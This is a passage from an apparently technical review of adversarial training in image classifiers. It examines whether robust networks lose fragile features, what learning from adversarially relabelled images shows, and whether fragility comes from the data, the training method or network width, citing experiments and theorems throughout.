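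In the sparse-coding model, too, the change can correctly be described as either a small correction to every feature or the loss of a non-robust feature. The dense mixture points along Mw*, and the inner product of Mw* with the input predicts the label almost perfectly, although a tiny perturbation can reverse it. This inner product is therefore a useful non-robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define the term. In the worked example with a million dimensions, purification changes about 2% of the squared weights but cuts the effect of an attack along Mw* from about 1.7 to about 0.01. The neurons of Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNet-34 also stayed strongly correlated with what they were before adversarial training, while robust accuracy rose from 0% to above 42%.

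A feature that no longer affects a network's output may still be detectable inside the network. In the one-neuron network, no later layer can recover the weak coordinates once their weights are zero. But suppose a second neuron had added them up, and adversarial training had only set that neuron's readout weight to zero. Although the output would no longer depend on the weak coordinates, a new readout could immediately use them again.

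The theories make different predictions about detectability. Purification leaves every dictionary feature easy to detect. In the patch model, the non-robust component is small but not zero, so a new readout might amplify it. In the toy autoencoders, a feature's direction can have almost no length, which makes the feature practically undetectable. The question that matters is therefore whether a predictive feature that clean training used becomes undetectable after adversarial training.

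A probe can seem to find a feature that the network has lost, because features that predict the same label also predict one another. For example, after the one-neuron network loses its weak weights, its output still has the same sign as the sum of the weak coordinates about 95% of the time. A fair test needs inputs on which the lost feature and the remaining ones predict different labels, but nobody knows the features in photographs well enough to choose such inputs.

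### New readouts on robust features

Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, tested whether a robust network's last hidden layer contains useful information that its readout ignores. They froze every layer of adversarially trained networks except the readout, then trained a new readout on clean images. This could raise clean accuracy noticeably, but it lowered robust accuracy by even more. The last hidden layer must have carried predictive information that the original readout had not used, and the fall in robustness suggests that much of it was fragile.

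However, this does not show that the information consists of the fragile features of a clean-trained network. Experiments by Loo and colleagues suggest that a readout can also become fragile by combining fairly robust features badly.

*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reports a different result from the same kind of test on a wide residual network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. Retraining only the final layers on clean images did not reduce robustness to 20-step PGD, and in one case slightly increased it.

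Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, trained new readouts on the frozen layers of ImageNet networks adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3. The new readouts had lower clean accuracy than the originals and were somewhat less robust. If the frozen layers had contained many unused predictive features, clean accuracy should have risen. But they used one simple training recipe for all the readouts, and those on ResNet-18 performed poorly, so better training might have recovered more.

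Carletti and colleagues also compared the feature maps inside clean-trained and robust networks. A feature map is the grid of outputs that one convolutional filter produces as it moves over an image. Robust networks had more near-duplicate maps (cosine similarity above 0.95), and so fewer distinct ones. They may detect fewer features, or they may store the same features several times, which helps against noise.

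We also can't tell from sparse autoencoder feature counts whether adversarial training removes whole features. A network could gain features overall, as some did in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, and still lose the fragile ones.

There is better evidence that the change reaches beyond the readout. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, retrained different parts of VGG and ResNet networks on clean or adversarial images. Retraining only the later layers did not make the networks robust, because attacks changed the outputs of the early layers too much for the later layers to classify them consistently. Robustness therefore requires changes to low-level features, though these could be small corrections or complete replacements.

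### Fragile patterns in the attacks themselves

We can also find out what a network responds to by training a second network on the perturbations that fool it. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image towards a target class, labelled it as that class, and trained a new network on the result. When they chose the target classes at random, an image's visible content had nothing to do with its new label, so the new network could learn only from the perturbations. It still classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly.

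When they computed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, this figure fell to 25.2%. In a harder version, all images from the same original class got the same wrong label, so the visible content misled the new network. The figure was then 43.7% with perturbations from the standard network and 5.8% with those from the adversarially trained one. Robust networks evidently respond much less to fragile patterns that predict the class. Since guessing would give 10%, the 25.2% result suggests that they still respond to some.

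*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) describes a similar test with adversarial examples collected during adversarial training. The checkpoint that had produced these examples was trained further on them, and the resulting network's accuracy on clean test images was above 55%. The paper concludes that such examples contain non-robust features. But the checkpoint could already classify clean images, so some of that accuracy may have come from its earlier training.

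The paper also argues that a network must memorise these fragile patterns to classify its adversarial training examples correctly. If so, prolonged adversarial training could teach a network fragile features as well as suppress them.

### Transfer to new tasks

Robust networks do well on new tasks, which they should not if adversarial training destroyed many generally useful features. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) froze all the layers before the readout in clean-trained and robust ImageNet networks, then trained a new linear readout for each of 12 other datasets. Average accuracy was higher with robust features on all 12, although by less than a quarter of a point on three of them. The table shows half of the results.

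| Dataset | Clean-trained features | Robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% |
| Textures | 70.32% | 70.38% |

These figures use the best training radius for each dataset, which was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for most of the others. Salman and colleagues suggest that large radii remove fine detail that some tasks need. In their example, the class depends on a single pixel, which differs by δ between classes. A clean-trained network can separate the classes however small δ is, but a network trained to ignore all perturbations up to ε may be unable to if δ is less than ε.

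To test this idea, they shrank every dataset's images to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, so that all had equally coarse detail. The relation between training radius and accuracy then became similar across datasets. This is some of the best evidence that adversarial training makes real information harder to recover, because the readouts were new and could have used any fine detail that was still linearly detectable. But resolution is only a rough proxy for fragility, and the experiment does not track any particular feature.

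A network could also transfer well after losing its fragile features. In one of the architectures tested, adversarial training at radius 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78%, while accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-10 rose from 96.08% to 97.27%. The network could have lost many features that help only with ImageNet and gained more widely useful ones.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that robust representations are approximately invertible, meaning an image can be roughly rebuilt from its activations. Robust networks therefore keep much of an image's visible content. But a perturbation within the radius can reverse a fragile feature, so a rebuilt image that differs from the original by more than the radius could look right and still have lost every fragile feature.

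### Similar activations, different sensitivities

Many studies compare networks by feeding them the same images and measuring how similar their activations are. The most common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), ranges from 0 to 1 and does not change when the activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled. When comparing one neuron from each network, CKA equals the squared correlation between their outputs.

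In the one-neuron example, the networks with and without the weak weights have a CKA of 0.89, but the largest shift an attacker can cause differs between them by a factor of 51. Ordinary inputs vary mostly along directions that both networks respond to, so the direction used in the attack has little effect on CKA.

Klabunde and colleagues used CKA and three other measures to compare networks of different designs trained at the same radius. On ImageNet, networks trained at larger radii had more similar activations by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only a measure based on nearest neighbours showed this trend.

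The study then used images altered to contain mainly the features that one network uses, as Ilyas and colleagues did for their robust dataset. On these images, similarity rose with the radius on all three datasets, so adversarial training seems to push different networks towards similar features. But on ordinary images the networks' predictions agreed less as the radius grew, which shows that similar activations can be misleading. The study does not compare clean-trained networks with robust ones, so it cannot show how much adversarial training changed the features.

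*Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) compares radii more directly, using a version of CKA that captures responses to small changes in the input. Layers were more similar between networks trained at radii 3 and 5 than between networks trained at radii 0.1 and 5. A network trained at radius 0.1 is close to a clean-trained one, so this suggests that the change grows with the radius.

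*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) compares a network's activations on clean images with its activations on attacked versions. The two sets of activations differed greatly in clean-trained networks but were similar in adversarially trained ones, whether or not the training used labels. This suggests that robust networks suppress fragile patterns in their hidden layers rather than just ignoring them at the readout. But a weak response to these patterns could remain without changing the similarity score much, and a probe might still amplify it.

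In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) measured sensitivity directly. If the matrix J describes how a layer responds to small changes in the input, the average squared response to a small step v is vᵀGv, where G is the average of JᵀJ over many images. They compared G between two groups of networks and found the image changes that one group responded to much more strongly than the other.

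They applied this to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with clean examples, PGD-based adversarial training, or one of its variants, TRADES or MART. They chose smooth distortions of the images using some of the networks and tested them on others. The score measures how differently two groups of networks respond, based on the correct class's lead over the other classes.

| Comparison | Separation |
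|---|---|
| Clean and PGD | 0.99 |
| Clean and TRADES | 1.22 |
| Clean and MART | 1.14 |
| PGD and TRADES | 0.28 |
| TRADES and MART | 0.22 |
| PGD and MART | −0.01 |

All three kinds of adversarial training changed the networks' sensitivities in similar ways, and the differences from clean training were already present in intermediate layers. Part of this difference may reflect overall sensitivity, because the method does not remove differences of scale. Smooth distortions are also very different from the faint patterns that attacks exploit. The experiment therefore shows that the networks' reliance on features changed substantially, but not whether any feature became undetectable.

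### Features shared by several classes

Adversarial training can also reduce a network's use of robust features, not just the fragile ones debated so far. Wei and colleagues studied cross-class features, such as wheels, which both cars and lorries have. To measure how much a network uses them, they multiplied each last-layer feature by its readout weight for the correct class and averaged the products over attacked images of that class, which gave one list of contributions per class. They then added up the positive cosine similarities between the lists of different classes. Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs, so the score can be at most 90.

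They trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at three ℓ∞ radii. The table gives the score for shared features, with robust accuracy in brackets.

| Stage of training | Radius 8/255 | Radius 12/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Most robust checkpoint | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
| Last epoch | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

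The use of shared features rose until robust accuracy peaked, then fell below its early level. The later fall in robust accuracy is called robust overfitting because robust accuracy on the training images is still rising.

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages of training. Early on, shared and class-specific features both help lower the loss. Later, shared features keep the loss from falling further, because a wheel raises the score for "lorry" even when the image shows a car. The network can lower its training loss more by relying on class-specific features, although the shared ones would still help it on new images.

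They support this account with a model of three classes, A, B and C. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. A feature that is present follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a feature that is absent is zero. The score for class A is

w₁·(A's own feature) + w₂·(the feature shared with B + the feature shared with C)

and the scores for B and C have the same form. The feature that A shares with B adds equally to both their scores, so it cannot help to tell A from B. It does help to tell A from C. A class's own feature helps against both rivals.

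An ℓ∞ attacker with radius ε can reduce A's lead over either rival by 2ε(w₁ + w₂), and will attack whichever lead is smaller. That lead depends on the weaker of A's two shared features, whose average is μ − σ/√π. Training therefore sets w₂ to zero once

ε > (μ − σ/√π)/2

but keeps w₁ positive for every radius below μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the network gives up the shared features at a radius of about 0.36 and its class-specific ones only at 0.5. Wei and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists, and that softer labels, which give some credit to the wrong classes, raise it.

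They also prove that increasing w₂ from zero to w₁ makes the correct class more likely to score higher than another class under attack. But this result compares the correct class with only one other class at a time. With the same μ and σ and a radius of 0.2, this increase raises the probability that the correct class scores higher than both others from 88% to 92%. At a radius of 0.4, it lowers that probability from 66% to 57%. So in this model, training drops the shared features only when they no longer improve robust accuracy. The model explains why larger radii discourage shared features, but not why losing them late in training would make a network less robust.

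The experiments support that link better. When the network learned from the softer predictions of a teacher network, robust overfitting was milder and the score for shared features hardly fell after the most robust checkpoint. In adversarial training with one-step attacks, robust accuracy sometimes collapses to nearly zero. In one such case, the score fell to 2.1.

The score includes the readout weights, so it measures reliance. It could fall because the network no longer detects wheels, or only because the readout gives them less weight. Training a new readout on the final checkpoint would help distinguish the two. Either way, the amount of change depends on when training stops, which matters for Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNet-34 experiment because they stopped training early.

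### Clean training as an aid

If clean training finds most of the robust features, it should prepare a network well for adversarial training. Two papers from 2025 report gains from using it this way.

In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the first 20 of 100 epochs of adversarial training with clean training. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 70.16% to 72.97%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed (36.23% and 36.21%). Training took about 17% less time, because clean epochs need no attacks. The networks became robust within a few epochs of the switch to adversarial training, as one would expect if their features needed only a modest correction.

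Longer clean phases were less successful:

| Clean epochs out of 100 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 40.13% |
| 10 | 68.41% | 40.42% |
| 20 | 68.41% | 40.17% |
| 30 | 68.14% | 40.13% |
| 40 | 67.14% | 39.11% |
| 50 | 64.02% | 36.8% |
| 60 | 62.1% | 35.06% |

The decline may not count against the idea that most of the learning happens during clean training, because networks with a long clean phase had fewer adversarial epochs and took smaller steps in them. The learning rate fell steadily over the 100 epochs, to about a third of its initial value by epoch 60. A fairer test would give a clean-trained network and a randomly initialised one the same number of adversarial epochs and the same learning rates.

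Zhou and Pei used clean training in two ways. They started adversarial training from a clean-trained network's weights, and they also used that network's softened predictions as labels. A further term in the loss encouraged the network to give the same answer on clean and attacked versions of an image. They measured the contribution of each part on CIFAR-10 by removing it:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
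|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.92% | 51.71% |
| Full method | 83.45% | 56.80% |
| Without the clean-trained starting weights | 82.50% | 55.72% |
| Without the clean-trained network's predictions | 82.20% | 55.34% |

Starting from the clean-trained weights added only about one point to each accuracy. Even without them, the method's robust accuracy was four points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training. The predictions also added only a little over a point. They carry information about the answers, such as which classes resemble each other, so this gain doesn't show that the two networks share features.

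Whether a clean-trained teacher helps also seems to depend on the size of the student network. Zhou and Pei tested five existing methods with such a teacher. All five gave lower robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training on ResNet-18, but higher on a much larger network. They conclude that the teacher's predictions are too difficult for a small network to learn while it is also becoming robust.

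These gains support the claim that clean-trained features are a useful starting point from which a network can quickly become robust, which is a weaker claim than the purification principle. But adversarial training from random weights reaches nearly the same robust accuracy, so it can find the necessary features without clean training first. Neither paper tracked individual features through the switch to adversarial training, so the clean-trained features might have needed only a little purification, or the network might have replaced many of them within a few epochs.

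## Does the fragility come from the data, the training method or limited width?

What adversarial training has to correct depends on why clean-trained networks are fragile. The three main explanations are the data, the training method and limited width. For each, theorists have built an artificial case in which it alone is enough to make a network fragile.

| Cause | A case where it is enough | What adversarial training has to do |
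|---|---|---|
| Predictive but fragile patterns in the data | One reliable coordinate and many weak ones (Tsipras and colleagues): every classifier with nearly perfect clean accuracy is fragile, however it was trained | Stop the network from using patterns that help on clean inputs, which costs clean accuracy |
| The bias of gradient descent | Perpendicular clusters (Frei and colleagues): a robust and accurate network exists, but clean training finds a fragile one | Steer training to the robust solution, with no necessary cost |
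| Too few dimensions | A linear classifier with a bottleneck (Stevinson and colleagues): the fragility disappears when the hidden layer is wide enough | Choose which features to give up or keep apart, which a wider network might not need to do |

It is much harder to tell which of these causes matters in real networks. The best-known evidence comes from networks that learned from mislabelled images.

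### Learning from mislabelled images

In the experiment described earlier, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks only on images perturbed towards a target class and labelled as that class. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes.

| Training images | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
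| Perturbed, with random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with one fixed target for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and his co-authors concluded that the perturbations contain real patterns that predict the class. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new networks would have learned nothing from them about clean images.

With random targets, another possible explanation is that the network learns from faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then pushes the feature slightly towards its value for the new label, which creates a weak correlation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy.

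Giving every image in a class the same wrong label rules this out. If every attacked cat image is labeled "dog", the robust feature still indicates "cat", so a network that relied on it would learn to classify clean cat images as dogs. The same argument rules out features that combine a useful robust part with a useless fragile part, because the attack would reverse only the useless part.

The experiment also bears on transfer, the fact that one perturbation can fool many networks. In 2014, Goodfellow et al. attributed this to the networks' linearity. Ilyas et al. suggested instead that different networks learn the same fragile patterns. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally on clean images instead.

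### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns. The attack lowers the sum of two losses:

L(f, x + δ, target class) + the average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, true class)

Here f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are ten other networks trained on the same task. The perturbation must therefore fool f while the other ten still recognise the image. Nakkiran compared this attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 networks, and then repeated the experiment with fixed targets, where each image's new label was the next class in the list.

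| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a newly trained network | After training on the relabelled images: picks the true class | After training on the relabelled images: picks the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 radius 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 radius 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

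The last two columns are for clean test images. A network predicts the true class if it has learned from the perturbations, and the next class if it has learned from the visible content. With Nakkiran's attack, networks learned almost entirely from the visible content. Even with PGD under the ℓ∞ norm, they learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause. They had claimed that fixing flaws in the networks would not be enough, because fragile patterns would remain useful. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's attacks neither transfer between networks nor provide useful training data, which strengthens the evidence that the two properties are linked.

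Another commenter, Eric Wallace, argued that the new network simply copies the first one through the labels and perturbations, as a student network copies a teacher. Engstrom and colleagues answered that a copied feature can classify new images correctly only if it is useful. This is a good answer to the claim that perturbations are meaningless, but it doesn't explain why the first network came to rely on that feature.

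### Sorting the two kinds of adversarial example

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) turns Nakkiran's idea into a measurement. It compares the average prediction of four other networks, which differ from the attacked one only in their random start, before and after the attack:

JS_Δ = (distance between their average predictions on the original and attacked images) / (typical distance for two clean images of the original and target classes)

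The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A value near 1 means the attack changed the other networks' predictions about as much as replacing the image with one of the target class would. A value near 0 means the attack exploited a flaw specific to one network, which the paper calls an adversarial bug. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.10.

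| ℓ∞ radius | Clean-trained network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Bugs are common among the weakest attacks. At the usual radius of 8/255, few of the successful PGD attacks on the clean-trained network were bugs, since almost all of them also moved the other networks' predictions. But over a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network at that radius were bugs, so adversarial training had not removed them all.

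Bugs are also less stable. When the researchers cropped, flipped, rotated or recoloured the attacked images slightly, 95% of ordinary PGD examples still fooled the network, but 86% of the examples made with Nakkiran's method were classified correctly again.

The paper attributes attacks with a high JS_Δ to features of the data. However, the measure only detects weaknesses that networks share, and networks with the same architecture, optimiser and training data could share a weakness because of the data, the training method or limited width.

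### Why perturbations can teach

A linear classifier shows how learning from mislabelled images can work. Suppose it learns by multiplying each training input x_n by its label y_n and adding up the results, which gives a weight vector w. An attacker then moves each input a distance ε along w, towards a random new label t_n. If a second classifier learns from the altered inputs in the same way, its weights are

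w′ = Σ t_n·x_n + ε·N·w/‖w‖

where N is the number of examples. In the first term, the random labels make the images largely cancel out, so its length grows only like √N. The second term grows like N. With 50,000 images of length 28 and a radius of 0.5, the first term has length about 6,300 and the second 25,000. The new weights therefore point almost the same way as the old ones (a cosine of 0.97), although the labels have nothing to do with the original images.

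*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. The proof assumes that the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another and that training continues indefinitely. The trained network then has a linear decision boundary, and each perturbation is a weighted sum of all the training examples. A network trained on randomly relabelled examples agrees with the original on most new inputs. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training examples and have little in common with the rest.

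The altered inputs must also be nearly perpendicular, which limits the radius to the order of √(d/N) for N examples with d coordinates each. With 50,000 examples, this limit is more than 200 times smaller than the usual order of √d.

The effect is broader than this. Kumano and colleagues trained networks on images perturbed toward random target labels. The networks reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the perturbations came from ℓ2 attacks and 55% when the attacks changed only a few pixels. They also trained networks on perturbations added to pure noise. Those networks classified 28% to 33% of handwritten digits correctly but did no better than chance on CIFAR-10.

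In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) removed the condition on the data by assuming a very wide network in the lazy regime, where the hidden neurons hardly change. For the simplest loss, the perturbation of x_n is parallel to

(T/N)·Σ_k y_k·Φ(x_n, x_k)·x_k + a small remainder

where T is the training time. For ReLU neurons, Φ is the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs, so training examples similar to x_n count for more. The theorem guarantees that the two networks classify a new input z in the same way if three conditions hold:

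- The main part of the first network's output on z is far enough from zero.
- The main part of the second network's output is also far enough from zero.
- The two main parts have the same sign.

A higher input dimension makes it easier to meet the two distance conditions. A larger radius, more examples and longer training also help, but only up to a point.

The required width grows at least as fast as the square of the input dimension, which for CIFAR-10 means more than nine million neurons, ignoring constants, though about 100 neurons were enough in simulations with 100-dimensional Gaussian data. A more serious limit is that lazy networks do not learn features, so the theorem describes perturbations made of raw training images. It cannot describe attacks on features that a deep network has learned, such as fur.

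This theorem is also weak evidence that the data cause the fragility, because it holds for any data distribution, even one without a special kind of fragile pattern. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) shows that a single gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d can fool lazy networks. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2% of the image's length, ignoring constants. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that even untrained networks have adversarial examples.

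### All three causes can produce the result

The linear calculation works for any accurate classifier, whatever made it fragile. Fragile patterns in the data can produce the mislabelled-data result, but so can the training method or limited width.

In the clustered data model, every cluster centre is a robust feature. With 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, clean training produces a network that relies on s, the signed sum of the centres. A clean input has a component of about 10 along s, in the direction of its class. After an attack of length 20 towards a random new label, every input has a component of at least about 10 along s in the direction of that label. A new network trained on the relabelled inputs can therefore learn s, which classifies clean inputs almost perfectly. Yet a nearest-centre classifier would withstand attacks of length up to nearly 71 on the same data.

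The dense mixtures that Allen-Zhu and Li trace to clean training have the same effect. In the worked example with a million dictionary directions, a typical clean input has a component of 0.001 along the mixture's direction. Suppose an attack adds 0.05 in that direction, towards a random label. A classifier that averages 10,000 such inputs, each multiplied by its new label, would classify about 94% of clean inputs correctly. The same method applied to 10,000 correctly labelled clean inputs would reach only about 53%. The perturbations are more informative than the clean inputs because the first network learned the direction from a much larger training set.

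Ilyas and colleagues would call both directions useful non-robust features. Their definition attributes the fragility to the data, even though a robust and equally accurate network exists and training fails to find it. Nakkiran objects that every distribution has non-robust features under this definition, because for any robust feature one can construct a fragile one that agrees with it on all natural inputs.

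Superposition can also produce the result. In the linear classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues studied, the best attack follows the first network's scoring rule for the target class minus its rule for the source class. When averaged over many source classes, the perturbations for one target class mostly reproduce the scoring rule for that class, which works on clean inputs. Gorton and Lewis give a similar explanation in words, saying that the attacks encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits".

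The 2020 survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* describes another result that supports the link between attacks and useful features. When researchers kept only the part of each test image that lay along the main directions of a set of adversarial perturbations, a network's accuracy barely changed. This shows that the perturbations lie along directions the network uses to classify images. But the same overlap occurs in any nearly linear network, so this result does not identify the cause of the fragility either.

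Transfer distinguishes the explanations slightly better:

| Source of fragility | Can relabelled images teach a new network? | Do attacks transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile patterns in the data | Yes | Yes, if networks learn the same patterns |
| Averaged features or dense mixtures | Yes | Yes, because the data and labels fix the direction |
| Superposition | Yes | Only if networks arrange their features alike |
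| Random weights or flaws of one network | No | No |

If superposition causes the fragility, a new network could learn from another network's adversarial perturbations even when few attacks transfer between them. Few attacks transferred between Stevinson's networks when the input features were uncorrelated, but a new network trained on the perturbations should still have learned the first one's scoring rule. Among the real image networks that Ilyas et al. tested, the architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also more vulnerable to transferred attacks. That favours the view that the weakness comes from the data and labels, but it does not rule out superposition, because nearly all attacks transferred between Stevinson's networks when the features were strongly correlated.

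### Changing one thing at a time

To separate the causes, researchers need to change the data, the training method or the width while keeping the other two fixed. Several studies have done this for one or two of these factors.

The clearest case is Nakkiran's artificial "adversarial squares" task. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels failed on almost every test image at a radius of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data. Engstrom and colleagues report that networks also stay robust on this task when every label is correct. The networks here become fragile only when some labels are wrong and training continues long enough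 to memorise them, so neither the data nor the training method is the sole cause.

For real images, Ilyas et al. changed only the data. They used a robust network to build a new dataset, and clean training on it gave substantial robustness. But *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* finds that fragile features reappear. At a radius of 8/255, about 90% of the successful attacks on a network trained on this kind of dataset had a JS_Δ of 0.10 or more. The researchers also used that network to build another dataset by the same method, and the images looked like those built from a clean-trained network. Clean training evidently produced fragile features from images built to contain robust ones.

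The same paper also changes only the optimiser. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) resembles adversarial training but perturbs the network's weights instead of its inputs. At each step, it finds a small weight change that raises the loss and trains the network to do well despite it. At radius 1/255 on CIFAR-10, SAM raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of successful attacks that were bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. These figures imply that bugs fooled the network on roughly three quarters fewer test images, while other attacks succeeded about as often as before.

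SAM did not make the shared features more robust. The average ℓ2 perturbation needed to change them was 0.38 with either optimiser, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. The choice of optimiser explains some of the fragility to very weak attacks, but this experiment gives no evidence that it explains the shared weaknesses that dominate at larger radii. Other training choices might explain those weaknesses. In the clustered model, for example, a different activation function or finer labels can prevent feature averaging.

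Experiments on width give little support to the idea that image classifiers are fragile mainly because they are too narrow. Widening the bottleneck in Stevinson's vision transformers barely raised robust accuracy. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained networks of different widths with the same λ, the weight that the loss gives to stability under attack. Wider networks had better clean accuracy, but attacks changed their predictions more often. Wu and colleagues found that wider networks need a larger λ to reach their full robustness.

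This does not refute the superposition theory, because widening a network does more than make room for features. It can also move the network closer to the lazy regime, and Wu et al. used the theory of that regime to explain why stability falls. A fair test would widen the network while adjusting the starting weights and learning rate so that its features still change by a similar amount during training.

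Gorton and Lewis instead controlled superposition in their toy autoencoders by making the features rarer. This changes the data but not the width, so it cannot separate those two causes. They acknowledge that they have no way to control superposition directly in real networks.

None of these studies varies all three factors on the same task. An experiment on artificial data could, for example by adding fragile patterns of adjustable strength to the clustered model and training networks of several widths with several methods. The data would be the cause if the fragility disappeared only when the fragile patterns were removed. Gradient descent would be the cause if the fragility persisted without those patterns in wide networks but disappeared with a different training method. Limited width would be the cause if widening the layer removed the fragility while the data and the amount of feature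 learning stayed fixed. The squares experiment suggests that the factors may also interact, so changing them one at a time might not be enough.

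## Which assumptions each result depends on

Most of the theories rest on theorems about artificial data. The table compares four of them, by Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues (labels that depend on a few hidden directions), Allen-Zhu and Li (sparse coding), Li and Li (patches), and Li and colleagues (clusters).

| | Hidden directions | Sparse coding | Patches | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The label depends on k directions, which are independent of the rest of the input | About k of d perpendicular dictionary directions are active in each input | A few strong robust patches and many weak non-robust ones | k perpendicular centres of length √d, plus noise |
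| Network | Two layers | Two-layer ReLU, frozen readout | Two-layer convolutional, smoothed ReLU | Two-layer ReLU, frozen readout |
| Starting weights | Clean-trained first layer, then frozen | Clean-trained network | Random | Small and random, clean training only |
| Attack | Worst case, ℓ2 | ℓ2, with one gradient step in training for the full guarantee | One gradient step, ℓ∞ | ℓ2, after training |
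| Radius | Constant as d grows | Slightly below 1/√k | About the strength of a non-robust patch | Order of √(d/k) |
| Training examples | Order of d for one direction, up to d² for several | Polynomial in d | Polynomial in d | Finite, with d at least of order k¹⁰ |
| Conclusion | Clean features are good enough | A small change to the weights brings robustness | Robust features overtake non-robust ones | Clean training averages the centres |

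Some of these assumptions only simplify the proofs, while others are needed for the conclusion. One way to tell them apart is to drop an assumption and repeat the rough calculation behind the theorem.

### Sparse coding

The dense mixture depends on the hidden coordinates being independent. In the worked example with a million directions, any other direction appears in only 0.0144% of the inputs that activate a neuron detecting one direction. The neuron therefore gains about 0.000144 times as much weight on that other direction as on its own. If two directions, such as fur and whiskers, appeared together half the time, the same calculation would give the fur neuron about half as much weight on whiskers as on fur. The two features would then be merged, and separating them would change 20% of the neuron's squared weight.

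Other properties of the data matter less. Symmetric coordinates keep the classes balanced and suit the paired ReLU units that Allen-Zhu and Li use to simplify the proof. They chose a perpendicular dictionary to show that the mixture does not come from overlapping features, and they report that the results extend to slightly overlapping features.

The ℓ2 theorem requires k above about d^(1/3). The ℓ∞ theorem allows k from a small power of d up to d^0.399, but it assumes that each dictionary direction is concentrated on a few input coordinates. With k = 144, purification could make the network 144 times as robust to ℓ∞ perturbations, but the theorem guarantees a factor of just 3.5, because it covers radii only up to about 1/k^1.75.

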